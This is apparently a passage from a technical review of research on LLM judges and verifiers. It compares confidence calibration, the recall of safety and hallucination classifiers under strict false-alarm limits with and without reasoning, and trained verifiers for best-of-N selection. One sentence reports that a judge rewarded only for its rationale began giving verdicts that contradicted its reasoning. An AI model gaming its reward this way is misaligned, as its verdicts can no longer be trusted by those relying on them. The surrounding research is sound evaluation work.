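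Finlay and colleagues also trained models with the two targets swapped. On mathematics, the smaller, 7-billion-parameter model had a slightly lower ECE with the swapped targets (0.024 against 0.028). But on three sets of questions unlike the training data, the matched targets gave a lower ECE at both sizes. Those three sets are the fairer test, because the researchers used the mathematics questions to choose which version of each model to report.

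When a judge states its confidence before reasoning, that confidence can only reflect how often it gets similar cases right. The token-based score of a verdict given without reasoning falls between CALIBER's two quantities, because it applies to a particular verdict but is not based on any written reasoning. A study that compares this score with confidence stated after reasoning therefore changes both the information available to the judge and the way confidence is expressed.

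### Why the studies disagree

Much of the conflict comes from whether confidence is measured as a figure the model states or as the probability of its answer token. After reasoning, a stated figure can reflect any doubts or failed checks in the text, while the answer token mostly repeats the conclusion.

In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) found a similar split in models that answer questions about images. Reasoning made token-based scores worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, even on tasks where it raised accuracy. Asking the model whether its answer was correct gave mixed results. But agreement across ten sampled answers remained a reliable guide to correctness and often became a better one. We would expect this if a reasoning model's uncertainty appears only as variation between runs.

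Task and model matter too. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked two much newer models for their confidence before and after solving problems, and got these values for ECE:

| Model | Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic puzzles | 0.483 | 0.286 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 |
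| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic puzzles | 0.341 | 0.472 |

Solving a trivia question made almost no difference to expected calibration error (ECE), perhaps because the model either remembers the fact or doesn't. Both models' confidence became more accurate on mathematics, where they have steps to check. On logic puzzles, GPT-5.4's calibration improved greatly but Claude Sonnet 4.6's got much worse, so the effect can depend on the model as well as the task.

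Kale obtained the second figure by showing the model the question and its own finished answer and telling it not to solve the problem again. This setup is close to pointwise judging with a bare score, except that the model is judging its own answer. It also means that the gain in mathematics came from reasoning written to solve the problem, not from reasoning about whether the solution was right.

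### Confidence in judges

*Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) measured calibration in judges directly. The judges reasoned about pairs of answers and then gave a verdict. The researchers compared the judges' stated confidence with the agreement among ten sampled verdicts. The table gives the ECE of two judges on four tests. PPE is a collection of answer pairs, some with a known correct answer and some with a human preference.

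| Test | Llama 70B, stated | Llama 70B, agreement | Qwen 32B, stated | Qwen 32B, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, correctness | 0.131 | 0.208 | 0.108 | 0.145 |
| PPE, preferences | 0.121 | 0.226 | 0.194 | 0.083 |
| JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.243 | 0.107 | 0.276 |
| RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.052 | 0.027 | 0.035 |

Agreement did worse than stated confidence in seven of these eight comparisons, so its good results with images don't necessarily apply elsewhere. One reason may be repeated mistakes, which probably also limited the gain from voting. Welch and colleagues focused on how well each score ranked the answers, but a score can rank answers well without being a good estimate of accuracy.

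The ECE figures on RewardBench are low partly because the test is easy for these judges. A judge that always reports 95% confidence has an ECE of 0.02 on a test where it is right 93% of the time, but 0.25 on one where it is right 70% of the time. A judge's calibration on an easy benchmark is therefore a poor guide to its calibration on hard cases.

Radharapu and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple model that estimates from the judge's internal activations whether the verdict is right. On JudgeBench, the probe cut the Llama judge's ECE from 0.145 to 0.077, but AUROC barely changed, from 0.580 to 0.581. The confidence scores became more realistic overall but were little better at distinguishing right verdicts from wrong ones. Every judge in the study reasoned first, so the study didn't test whether bare verdicts would be better or worse calibrated.

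The choice between stated and token-based confidence also matters for judges. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, a pairwise judge had an average calibration error of 0.12 when asked to state the probability that one answer was better, compared with 0.27 when its token probabilities were used. Token-based scores can be far too high after reasoning. In Yaldiz and colleagues' moderation test, the verdict tokens had probabilities close to 1, but the verdicts were wrong often enough to imply an ECE of roughly 0.15 or more.

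A judge can even be highly confident in two verdicts that contradict each other. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), judges compared pairs of search results in both orders. On one dataset, a Gemma judge's average confidence was 0.979 when its preference was right and 0.964 when it was wrong. In around 75% of the cases where a judge's preference flipped with the order, its confidence was above 0.95 both times. At most one of two contradictory verdicts can be right, so the judge's accuracy on those pairs was at most 50%, at least 45 percentage points below its confidence.

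## Which mode catches more when few false alarms are allowed?

Calibration describes a judge's confidence across all its verdicts, but a small share of those verdicts can make a safety filter fail. A filter that wrongly blocks one harmless message in ten will soon drive people away from a chat service. The operator may therefore cap the share of harmless messages the filter flags, perhaps at 1%, and then look for the judge that catches the most harmful messages within that limit.

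Comparing the modes at a low false-positive rate requires a score and a threshold. Let *s*(*x*) be the judge's probability that message *x* is harmful, and suppose the filter flags *x* when *s*(*x*) ≥ *t*. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the filter flags, and recall is the share of harmful messages that it flags. Both depend on *t*.

The default threshold is 0.5, which follows the verdict the judge considers more likely. At a higher threshold, the judge flags fewer messages, both harmful and harmless. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate is the highest recall that any threshold gives while flagging at most 1% of the harmless messages. With 9,900 harmless messages, the limit is 99 false alarms, so the threshold must be above the 100th-highest score among them. If the judge confidently scores 100 harmless messages as harmful, the threshold can end up above the scores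 of most harmful messages, however well the judge does on the rest.

Detectors with similar AUROC, which covers all thresholds, can still differ in how much they catch when few false alarms are allowed. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) compares detectors that read a model's internal activations. Two of them differed by only 0.007 in average AUROC, but at a 1% false-positive rate one caught 79.7% of the harmful prompts and the other 70.6%.

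When a verifier gives only a label and no score, the operator can't adjust a threshold to limit false alarms. In *Auditing the Judge*, a Qwen2.5 verifier of school arithmetic had an AUROC of 0.582 based on its yes-or-no verdicts alone and 0.873 based on its probability of "yes".

### Apple's comparison

The main evidence on reasoning comes from *Reasoning's Razor*, in which Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues at Apple (2025) ran the same judges with and without reasoning on two tasks. In safety detection (nine datasets), the judge decided whether a user's message or a model's response was unsafe. In hallucination detection (six datasets), it read a question, a source text and an answer, and decided whether the source supported the answer.

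The off-the-shelf judges were five ordinary Llama and Qwen models, which reasoned when prompted to, and three reasoning models, which reasoned unless the researchers inserted an empty thinking section. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on about 128,000 safety examples with rationales and tested Lynx-8B and Lynx-70B, two existing models fine-tuned to detect hallucinations.

Chegini and colleagues got a score without reasoning by adding the start of a reply to the prompt, up to where the label goes, and reading the probabilities of the next token. To get a score with reasoning, they let the model finish its rationale before adding the same opening. For safety classification, the score was the probability of "Unsafe" divided by the combined probability of the two labels.

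This is a cleaner test than most, because the judge without reasoning wrote nothing at all before its verdict. The results for ten combinations of task and model, in per cent, were:

| Task | Judge | Accuracy, bare | Accuracy, reasoned | Recall at 1%, bare | Recall at 1%, reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 76.9 | 80.6 | 40.0 | 13.8 |
| Safety | Llama-3-8B | 80.0 | 77.7 | 31.8 | 29.5 |
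| Safety | Qwen2.5-32B | 80.5 | 81.8 | 36.1 | 24.1 |
| Safety | QwQ-32B | 80.4 | 80.6 | 31.7 | 8.1 |
| Safety | R1-Qwen-32B | 81.9 | 80.2 | 39.9 | 22.3 |
| Hallucination | Lynx-8B | 71.9 | 83.0 | 46.5 | 35.4 |
| Hallucination | Lynx-70B | 76.4 | 86.5 | 55.9 | 52.7 |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-32B | 81.7 | 83.8 | 51.0 | 32.6 |
| Hallucination | QwQ-32B | 81.4 | 85.8 | 51.8 | 39.2 |
| Hallucination | K2-Think | 83.1 | 85.7 | 54.4 | 53.3 |

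Reasoning raised accuracy in 16 of the 19 combinations but lowered average recall at a 1% false-alarm rate in all 19. The loss ranged from about one point to 26.

Much of the fine-tuned safety model's 26-point loss comes from the fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, reasoning lowered the model's recall by only 2.3 points. Training on the safety examples then raised its recall without reasoning by 8.2 points and lowered its recall with reasoning by 15.7 points. The gap between 13.8% and 40.0% therefore isn't a good estimate of how much recall an ordinary judge loses by reasoning.

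The gap also narrows as more false alarms are allowed. At a 5% false-positive rate, the fine-tuned safety model caught 46.0% with reasoning and 62.6% without. Lynx-8B caught slightly more with reasoning at that rate (60.5% against 59.0%), and clearly more at a 15% rate.

Some of the individual datasets are too small for such a strict limit, so the averages are more reliable. The published percentages for XSTest, one of the safety sets, imply 78 harmful responses and 368 harmless ones, so a 1% limit allows three false alarms. The fine-tuned model's recall there was 78.2% without reasoning and zero with it, but four harmless responses confidently flagged as harmful would be enough to cause the zero.

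### Out of 10,000 messages

Suppose a service receives 9,900 harmless messages and 100 harmful ones, and that the fine-tuned safety model's average rates apply to them:

| Setting | False alarms | Harmful messages caught | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict, 1% limit | 99 | 40 | 29% |
| Reasoned verdict, 1% limit | 99 | 14 | 12% |
| Reasoned verdict, default threshold | 1,515 | 77 | 5% |

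The last row uses the reasoning model's default false-positive rate of 15.3% and its recall of 76.9%. At these rates, the model catches more harmful messages than in any other row, but 19 in 20 of its alarms are false. Even in the best row, most alarms are false because harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1.

A real service would probably do somewhat worse than the first two rows. Recall at 1% assumes a threshold that fits the test data exactly, and the averages combine datasets that each had their own threshold. An operator has to pick one threshold in advance and apply it to every input. This may be harder after reasoning, because so many scores are close to 1 that a tiny change in the threshold could add or remove many alarms.

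### How confidence climbs

Chegini and colleagues looked for the cause by stopping the rationale after each token and reading the verdict probabilities. In one example, a user asks for a script for a 60-second YouTube video about making money with AI tools. The request is harmless, and Llama-3-8B gave "unsafe" a probability of 9% before it wrote anything. While the rationale described the request as a creative project that could be educational, the probability stayed around or below 10% and at times fell to zero. After the word "However", the model wrote that the request lacked context, and then that the topic might attract people vulnerable to scams. By the end of the rationale, the probability had risen to 99%.

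The researchers then averaged the same measurement over many false alarms, for several models and both tasks. The average probability of the wrong verdict rose throughout the rationale to nearly 1. With reasoning, most of the fine-tuned model's scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, including those for wrong verdicts. Without reasoning, more scores fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and wrong verdicts tended to have the more moderate scores.

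The averages include only cases that ended as false alarms, and any set of cases chosen for ending above 0.5 will tend to show a rise. So they don't show that reasoning pushes harmless messages towards "unsafe" in general, and for Llama-3-8B it did the opposite. Without reasoning, that model flagged 1,095 safe texts. Reasoning cleared 705 of them and wrongly flagged 63 others, leaving 453 false alarms. Reasoning therefore reduced false alarms by more than half at the default threshold, but the remaining ones were harder to remove by raising the threshold.

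Reasoning must have changed the order of the scores as well as making them more extreme, putting more harmless texts level with or above harmful ones. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate depends only on the order of the scores, so it would have stayed the same if reasoning had just stretched them towards 0 or 1 without changing their order. The order may have changed because the verdict token mostly copies the rationale's conclusion, as the reasoning swap suggests, and so can't separate right conclusions from wrong ones.

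A rough calculation shows how little order was left. Let *R* and *F* be a judge's recall and false-positive rate at the default threshold. If the scores of the flagged cases were in random order, tightening the limit to 1% would keep the same fraction of right and wrong alarms, so

recall at 1% ≈ *R* · 0.01 / *F*

On BeaverTails, a safety dataset, QwQ-32B caught 20.8% of unsafe responses without reasoning and 5.0% with reasoning when the false-positive rate was limited to 1%. With reasoning, it caught 81.7% at its default false-positive rate of 17.3%. Choosing at random among the responses it flagged at that default rate would catch 4.7% at the 1% limit. On three other safety datasets, the model with reasoning did worse than random choice would.

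The loss doesn't seem to depend on how the labels are written. In the March 2026 version of their paper, Chegini and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen2.5-32B with upper-case and lower-case labels. Bare verdicts still had higher recall on all three datasets they tried, though on one the gap was only 4 to 7 points.

### Where reasoning caught more

The calculation also helps explain the main exception, the hallucination dataset CovidQA. At a 1% false-positive rate, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of the unsupported answers with reasoning and 26.6% without. Chegini and colleagues attribute this to the model's default false-positive rate with reasoning, which was only 2.4% on this dataset. The threshold therefore had to remove little more than half of the false alarms, and recall would have been 38% even if the flagged answers had been ranked at random. The other three off-the-shelf models with 32 billion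 parameters and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model also did better with reasoning on CovidQA, while the smaller models and both Lynx models did better without.

Reasoning can make a judge more accurate without helping it catch more errors under a strict false-alarm limit. On DROP, where checking an answer can take counting or arithmetic, reasoning raised QwQ-32B's accuracy from 54.7% to 80.4%. But with reasoning, the model still flagged 31.2% of the supported answers at its default threshold, and its recall at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 7.0% to 6.4%. So a reasoning judge may be the better choice under a strict limit too if it already makes very few false alarms by default. An operator can measure its default false-alarm rate on a labelled sample without access to token probabilities.

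### Stated confidence

Verbalised confidence behaves differently. Chegini and colleagues asked QwQ-32B for a label and a confidence from 0 to 100, and used either the stated figure or the label's token probability as the score. These are the average recalls on safety at a 1% false-positive rate:

| Score | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Token-based | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Verbalised | 10.0% | 15.5% |

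Reasoning improved recall for the stated figure, which fits the calibration results for stated confidence, but recall remained low. It was zero on five of the nine datasets without reasoning and on four with it. The researchers' conclusion that token-based scores are far better under a strict limit holds only without reasoning. With reasoning, the two averages are almost equal, and on OpenAI's moderation dataset the stated figure caught 29.0%, compared with 6.7% for token-based scores.

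Part of the measured drop in recall with reasoning also depended on the prompt's wording. When QwQ-32B reasoned first, its token-based recall was 8.1% with the ordinary safety prompt and 16.8% when the prompt also asked for a confidence figure. Without reasoning, the two prompts gave nearly the same recall (31.7% and 30.6%).

The stated and token-based scores ranked the texts similarly, with an average rank correlation above 0.8 in both modes, so a recall of zero doesn't mean that the stated scores were meaningless. Recall can fall to zero because models state very few different numbers. If 3% of harmless messages share the highest confidence the judge ever states, a threshold that includes them breaks the 1% false-alarm limit, and any higher threshold catches nothing.

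*The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) tested nine models on three sets of yes-or-no questions. When a model stated a single confidence for each case, there were between 1 and 13 usable thresholds, depending on the model and dataset, even where the scores ranked the cases well. GPT-4o-mini had only two on one dataset. Recalibrating the scores doesn't help, because it can't separate cases that were given the same score.

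### Stricter prompts and averaged scores

One possible remedy is to tell the judge to rule "unsafe" only if it is, say, 90% certain. On ToxicChat, a set of real user messages, this raised recall with reasoning at a 1% false-alarm rate from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think. Merely lowering all the scores would not have produced this gain, because the researchers reset the threshold each time. The instruction probably led more rationales for borderline harmless messages to end in "safe". Bare verdicts gained less from the instruction but still had better recall overall.

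Making the judge argue both sides raised recall less than removing the rationale did. Chegini and colleagues had Llama-3-8B list reasons why a text might be safe and reasons why it might be unsafe before ruling. On one safety dataset, recall at a 1% false-alarm rate was 15.9% with ordinary reasoning, about 21% with two-sided reasoning, and 44.0% with bare verdicts. One-sided argument therefore explains only a small part of the recall lost to reasoning on that dataset.

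The most successful remedy was to run the judge in both modes and average the two scores:

*s* = (*s*<sub>bare</sub> + *s*<sub>reasoned</sub>) / 2

Suppose reasoning gives three messages a score of 0.99 each, while their bare scores are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The averages are 0.945, 0.795 and 0.595. All three stay above 0.5, so the default verdict is still the one the judge reasoned its way to, but the bare scores now put the messages in order. On hallucination detection, the results were:

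| Judge | Measure | Bare | Reasoned | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Accuracy | 81.4% | 85.8% | 86.0% |
| QwQ-32B | Recall at 1% | 51.8% | 39.2% | 58.0% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | Accuracy | 81.4% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | Recall at 1% | 51.3% | 35.0% | 55.9% |

Averaging keeps accuracy at the level of the reasoned verdicts and raises recall above that of either mode, as the example predicts. On CovidQA, it raised QwQ-32B's recall to 79.2%.

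In Chegini and colleagues' tables, averaging sometimes does worse than the better mode, although they report that it always matches or beats it. On DROP, R1-Qwen-32B's recall was 14.6% with reasoning and 8.0% with averaged scores. On safety, averaging gave lower recall than bare verdicts for two of the five ordinary models, and the gain for the other three was at most 1.3 points. For Qwen2.5-32B, recall fell from 36.1% to 33.0%. Averaging also saves no computation, because the judge still has to reason about every case.

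### Later tests

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication, and it supports the result. Na compared GuardReasoner-1B, a safety judge that writes a rationale, with a smaller model that only assigns labels. Both had learned from the same safety dataset that Apple used for fine-tuning. At a 1% false-positive rate, the reasoning judge caught 10.1% of harmful cases and the label-only model caught 44.8%. But the label-only model also has a different architecture and newer pretraining, which could account for some of the gap. Na also trained two judges that differed only in whether they reasoned, but didn't report what share of harmful cases they caught at that false-positive rate.

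The same study casts some doubt on the explanation that the judge's confidence climbs as it writes its rationale. Na trained a probe on the reasoning judge's internal state at the verdict and applied it to earlier points in the rationale. The probe's average confidence in "harmful" was about 0.67 both near the start and at the end, which suggests that the verdict was already set before the judge wrote its reasons. Sampling new rationales changed the majority verdict on only about 5% of inputs. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), resampling changed 2.5% of another reasoning judge's verdicts on text.

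These findings are partly compatible with Apple's. A judge may lean towards a verdict from the start, and the probability of the verdict token may still become more extreme as the text makes the conclusion explicit. Average confidence over all inputs can stay flat while confidence rises in some cases and falls in others. But the verdict can't have been fixed in advance in the YouTube example, where the probability of "unsafe" went from 9% to 99%. If resampled verdicts rarely change, running a reasoning judge several times may do little to restore the order of its scores.

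Tests of newer models mostly use a default threshold, so they measure accuracy rather than recall under a strict limit on false alarms. Even at the default threshold, reasoning doesn't always help. In *GMP* (2026), a benchmark for moderating content under explicit rules, DeepSeek-V3.1's macro-F1 fell from 0.57 to 0.47 with thinking on. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) found that every model it tested had a better F1 without thinking, though the thinking budgets were small.

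Reasoning can also reduce false alarms a little. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), where AI judges checked legal citations, reasoning lowered the false-positive rate from 15.6% to 13.1% on court opinions and from 14.6% to 14.4% on briefs. Both rates are still far above 1%, as is the lowest rate of any model in the study, 4.1% for Claude Opus 4.6.

*HelpMeOut* (2026) shows why finding out which mode catches more requires comparing them at the same false-positive rate, not at a default threshold. Its judges watched for mistakes as people carried out household tasks. With reasoning on, models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised a first alarm at the right point in 42% to 50% of the episodes that contained a mistake, but they also raised alarms in 30% to 77% of the correct ones. With reasoning off, several models gave scores near zero at almost every step, so they would raise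 hardly any alarms at a threshold of 0.5.

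## Do verifiers trained for the task still need to write reasons?

Most of the judges so far were general-purpose models that researchers had prompted, not trained, to judge. A model trained on thousands of labelled solutions might learn to spot errors without writing anything. But training can't remove the limit on what a model can compute in one forward pass, so long checks may still need written steps.

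Trained verifiers are mostly used for best-of-N selection. A solver model writes N solutions to a problem, the verifier scores each one, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. A verifier can help only if at least one solution is right. If 3 of 16 are right, a random pick succeeds 19% of the time and a perfect verifier always succeeds.

### Three designs

*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of turning a language model into a verifier. All three train the model on problems *x* with correct solutions *y*⁺ and incorrect solutions *y*⁻.

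A number-only verifier never produces text. It reads the problem and the solution, takes the model's raw score *z* for one special token, and converts it into a number between 0 and 1:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>)

Training pushes this number up for correct solutions and down for incorrect ones by minimising

−log *r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − log(1 − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻))

A yes-or-no verifier keeps the model's ordinary output. The prompt ends by asking whether the answer is correct, and the training target is the single token "Yes" or "No". Its score is the probability of "Yes":

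*r*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(Yes | *x*, *y*)

A reasoning verifier has a longer target, a rationale *c* followed by "Yes" or "No", and it learns to predict every token of both. To score a solution, it samples *K* rationales and averages the probability of "Yes" after each:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = (1/*K*) Σ<sub>k</sub> *p*(Yes | *x*, *y*, *c*<sub>k</sub>)

If 24 of 32 rationales end in a near-certain "Yes" and the rest in "No", the average is about 0.75, which reflects some of the uncertainty that is lost with a single rationale. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes one mixed design, CLoud, which writes a critique but then outputs a number through a separate scoring layer.

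### The 2024 results

Zhang and colleagues tested small Gemma models as verifiers on two word puzzles (joining the last letters of words and sorting words alphabetically) and on school arithmetic. The yes-or-no verifier did about as well as the number-only verifier or slightly better. The reasoning verifier, with *K* = 32, did substantially better than both. Most of the gain therefore came from the rationale rather than from expressing the verdict as a word.

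On the word puzzles, best-of-N selection with the reasoning verifier raised the share of problems solved from 5% to 45.3%, close to what a perfect verifier would have achieved. On arithmetic, it raised the score of the solver, Gemini 1.0 Pro, from 73% to 93.4%. The verifiers trained on arithmetic also worked on harder mathematics. On competition problems, the reasoning verifier needed only 5 solutions per problem to match the number-only verifier with 32. These are the results on four mathematics subjects from MMLU:

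| Subject | One solution | Number-only verifier | Reasoning verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High school | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

The reasoning verifier's lead grows with difficulty, as we would expect if harder checks take more steps. But the last two subjects have only about 100 questions each, so a three-point lead there amounts to about three questions.

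Averaging over just two sampled rationales beat using the single most likely one, and more samples helped further. But this takes a lot of compute. With 16 solutions to each arithmetic problem and 32 rationales for each solution, the verifier writes 512 rationales per problem.

The quality of the training rationales also mattered. For the word puzzles, a program could write perfect rationales. For arithmetic, Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote them, and the researchers kept those that reached the right verdict. This is a weak filter by itself, since a guessed verdict is right half the time. Showing Gemini a correct solution while it wrote the rationales made the resulting verifier significantly better, and so did training on several rationales per solution.

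Even so, the verifier's reasoning could be wrong when its verdict was right. In one example, Carol spends 4 hours writing a song, 2 hours recording it and 90 minutes editing it, and the task is to find the percentage of time spent editing. The candidate correctly totals the time at 7.5 hours, but divides 90 minutes by 7.5 hours and answers 12%. The number-only verifier gave this solution a score of 0.84, and the reasoning verifier gave it 0.25. The reasoning verifier found the real mistake and gave the right answer, 20%, but it also marked the correct total as an error.

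### Learning to reason by reinforcement

A verifier trained on existing rationales can only learn to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, the verifier writes its own rationales, and training favours those that lead to good verdicts.

Shi and Jin (2025), in *Heimdall*, trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model this way, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for an incorrect one. They left out problems that the solver always or never got right, because the verifier could learn to judge those by the problem's difficulty without checking the solution. The model's accuracy in judging solutions to AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 62.5% to 94.5% during training, and to 97.5% with a vote over 64 verdicts. Shi and Jin also used AIME 2024 to choose which version of the model to keep, so the 96.0% they got by voting on AIME 2025 is the fairer figure. The model already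 wrote reasons when it scored 62.5%, so the gain reflects learning to reason better and doesn't show how writing reasons compares with giving only a verdict.

The reward in *Heimdall* does not encourage the verifier to express doubt. *Calibrated Reasoning* (Garg, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Explanatory Verifier, which reasons about two solutions and then rates each from 0 to 10. A rating *v* becomes a probability *q* = 0.1 + 0.08*v*, and the reward is log *q* if the solution is correct and log(1 − *q*) if it isn't. A rating of 10 earns −0.11 when the solution is correct and −2.30 when it is wrong, while a rating of 5 earns −0.69 either way. A verifier that is 70% sure that a solution is correct maximizes its expected reward by rating it 7.5.

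Before training, Qwen3-8B gave high ratings to nearly everything. During training, its accuracy rose for every kind of pair, including pairs of wrong solutions, which majority voting can't detect. The ratings of right and wrong solutions also moved further apart and varied less. The wider gap mainly shows that the ratings separate right from wrong, which is what AUROC measures, although Garg and colleagues describe the change as better calibration. A rating also can't be read directly as a probability, since 10 covers everything from 90% upwards.

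The trained verifier saved computation by letting the system stop after two solutions and generate more only if the verifier rejected both. With Qwen3-32B as the solver, this reached 77% on AIME 2025 with three-quarters of the tokens that voting used. The rationale also served as feedback for a model writing a final answer, which raised GPT-OSS-20B's score on AIME 2025 from 65% to 71%, or about two problems in 30. The comparisons are with the untrained model and with methods that use no verifier, so they don't show how a trained verifier without a rationale would have done.

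*CoVerRL* (2026) compares thinking and non-thinking versions of a small Qwen3 model trained to verify answers by reinforcement learning. With thinking mode off, the model's replies shrank from more than 500 tokens to stock phrases such as "The answer is correct" within 100 training steps. It verified less accurately than the thinking version throughout training.

A judge rewarded only for its verdicts can still write poor rationales. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) multiplies the reward for the verdict by a reward for the quality of the rationale, which produced better judges than rewarding the verdict alone. Rewarding only the rationale failed because the model began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasoning.

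### Training without the rationale

The largest reported loss from removing the rationale comes from Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026), in *ThinknCheck*. They trained a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters to decide whether a document supports a claim, using 24,100 examples with rationales written by GPT-4o-mini. A second version learned only the verdicts. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on supported and unsupported claims, so guessing gets 50:

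| Verifier | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained, bare verdict | 55.7 |
| Untrained, reasons first | 51.4 |
| Trained on verdicts only | 57.5 |
| Trained to reason first | 78.1 |

Asking the untrained model to reason made it worse, so the gain came from learning how to reason about this task. But the drop from 78.1 to 57.5 probably overstates how much a verifier loses by not writing reasons. AlignScore, a model about a third of the size that outputs only a score, reached 70.4 on the same benchmark, and the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck reached 77.4 without explanations. A fault in how the verdict-only version was trained or scored seems likely. On a set of scientific claims, it scored 21.7, so reversing every verdict would have given 78.3, well above the reasoning version's 64.7.

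Rao and colleagues found that the verifier was most accurate with medium-length rationales. With very short ones, it too readily accepted claims that reused the document's wording, and with very long ones, it rejected too many supported claims. But harder cases tend to produce longer rationales, so length may not be the cause of these differences in accuracy.

Even a verifier with the correct answer in its prompt can need to reason, if the candidate's answer is in a different form. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SCI-Verifier*, trained Qwen3 models to decide whether scientific answers were equivalent to a reference, such as two forms of the same formula. Training on the same data without reasoning caused a substantial drop in performance. Short rationales were enough, and training on full-length ones brought no improvement. The researchers also compared their verifiers with others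 that output a single token, on two benchmarks from other groups:

| Verifier | Tokens written | VerifierBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-8B | 1 | 78.0% | 83.2% |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 1 | 85.6% | 87.5% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 1 | 89.9% | 88.3% |
| SCI-Verifier-4B | 470–703 | 92.4% | 88.9% |
| SCI-Verifier-8B | 394–637 | 93.0% | 90.3% |

The two smaller one-token verifiers are about the same size, but their scores on VerifierBench differ by 7.5 points. The better of them trails SCI-Verifier-8B by the same amount, so the choice of training data can matter as much as the rationale. A larger model can also make up for some of the missing rationale, since CompassVerifier-32B was only 3.1 points behind SCI-Verifier-8B on the first test and 2.0 points behind on the second.

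In *ScalePRM* (2025), Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues found a case where the rationale lowered accuracy. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-14B to find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. One wrote only "correct" or "incorrect" for each step and then an overall verdict, while the other also explained each label. With the best training labels, which came from a vote over 16 checks of each solution, the version without explanations scored 67.5 and the other 65.7, on a measure that balances accuracy on correct and incorrect solutions. The gap grew to 4.1 points when the training data came from a single check, so poor rationales may do more harm than poor labels. Unlike a verifier that gives only one verdict on the whole solution, the version without explanations still has its step labels as intermediate results to build on.

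The order reversed when Rahman and colleagues used the verifiers to train a solver. The solver averaged 47.4% on six mathematics tests with rewards from the explaining verifier and 44.1% with rewards from the other. The reward depended on the overall verdict, not on finding the first error, so the explaining verifier may have been better at overall verdicts. Some of the difference could be chance, since the solver trained with the explaining verifier led by one problem in 30 on each of the two AIME tests.

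Checking step by step can also make a reasoning verifier less reliable. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, trained number-only and reasoning verifiers to judge either the whole solution or every step. Across 14 subjects including law, the reasoning verifier that judged whole solutions was the most reliable, but the one that judged steps wasn't competitive. It stops at the first mistake, so it rejects solutions that later correct it. The verifier's own errors also accumulate over many steps. If a verifier judges each step correctly 98% of the time, independently, it will pass a flawless 30-step solution only about 55% of the time (0.98³⁰).

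Rationales may help most when clean labels are scarce, because a rationale gives the model hundreds of tokens to learn from instead of the single bit in a label. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) reports that a reasoning verifier trained on 8,000 step labels beat verifiers that output only a number and were trained on about 100 times as many labels. In *RationalRewards* (2026), a model that judges generated images needed 10 to 20 times less training data when it wrote reasons.

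### Training with rationales and dropping them at use

A verifier could learn from rationales and then give verdicts without writing any, which would save computation. The evidence that this works is mixed. Without the feedback it had learned to write, Prometheus-2-7B did far worse, while Apple's safety classifier lost little accuracy without its rationales and caught more unsafe cases under a strict limit on false alarms. In mathematics, Zhang and colleagues found that a verifier that answers only yes or no improved when it was also trained to write correct solutions, though too much of this training made it worse. A direct test would train one verifier on rationales and another on labels alone, then compare their verdicts when neither writes reasons.

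### What the same computation could buy

Rationales compete with other uses of the same computation. A system could instead generate more solutions and return the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared the two at equal cost. If a system writes *S* solutions and *V* rationales for each, and a rationale is λ times as long as a solution, the cost measured in solutions is

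*C* = *S* · (1 + λ*V*)

Their trained verifiers wrote up to twice as much as the solver, so 8 solutions with 32 rationales each cost as much as 8 · (1 + 2 · 32) = 520 solutions. Earlier comparisons had held the number of solutions fixed and left out the cost of verifying. On that basis, the trained Llama verifier appeared to match voting with a quarter of the solutions. At equal cost, the results were very different:

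| Model | Test | Computation to match voting | Best reported gain over voting | Computation for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | AIME 2024 | 16× | almost double | 256× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, untrained | MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
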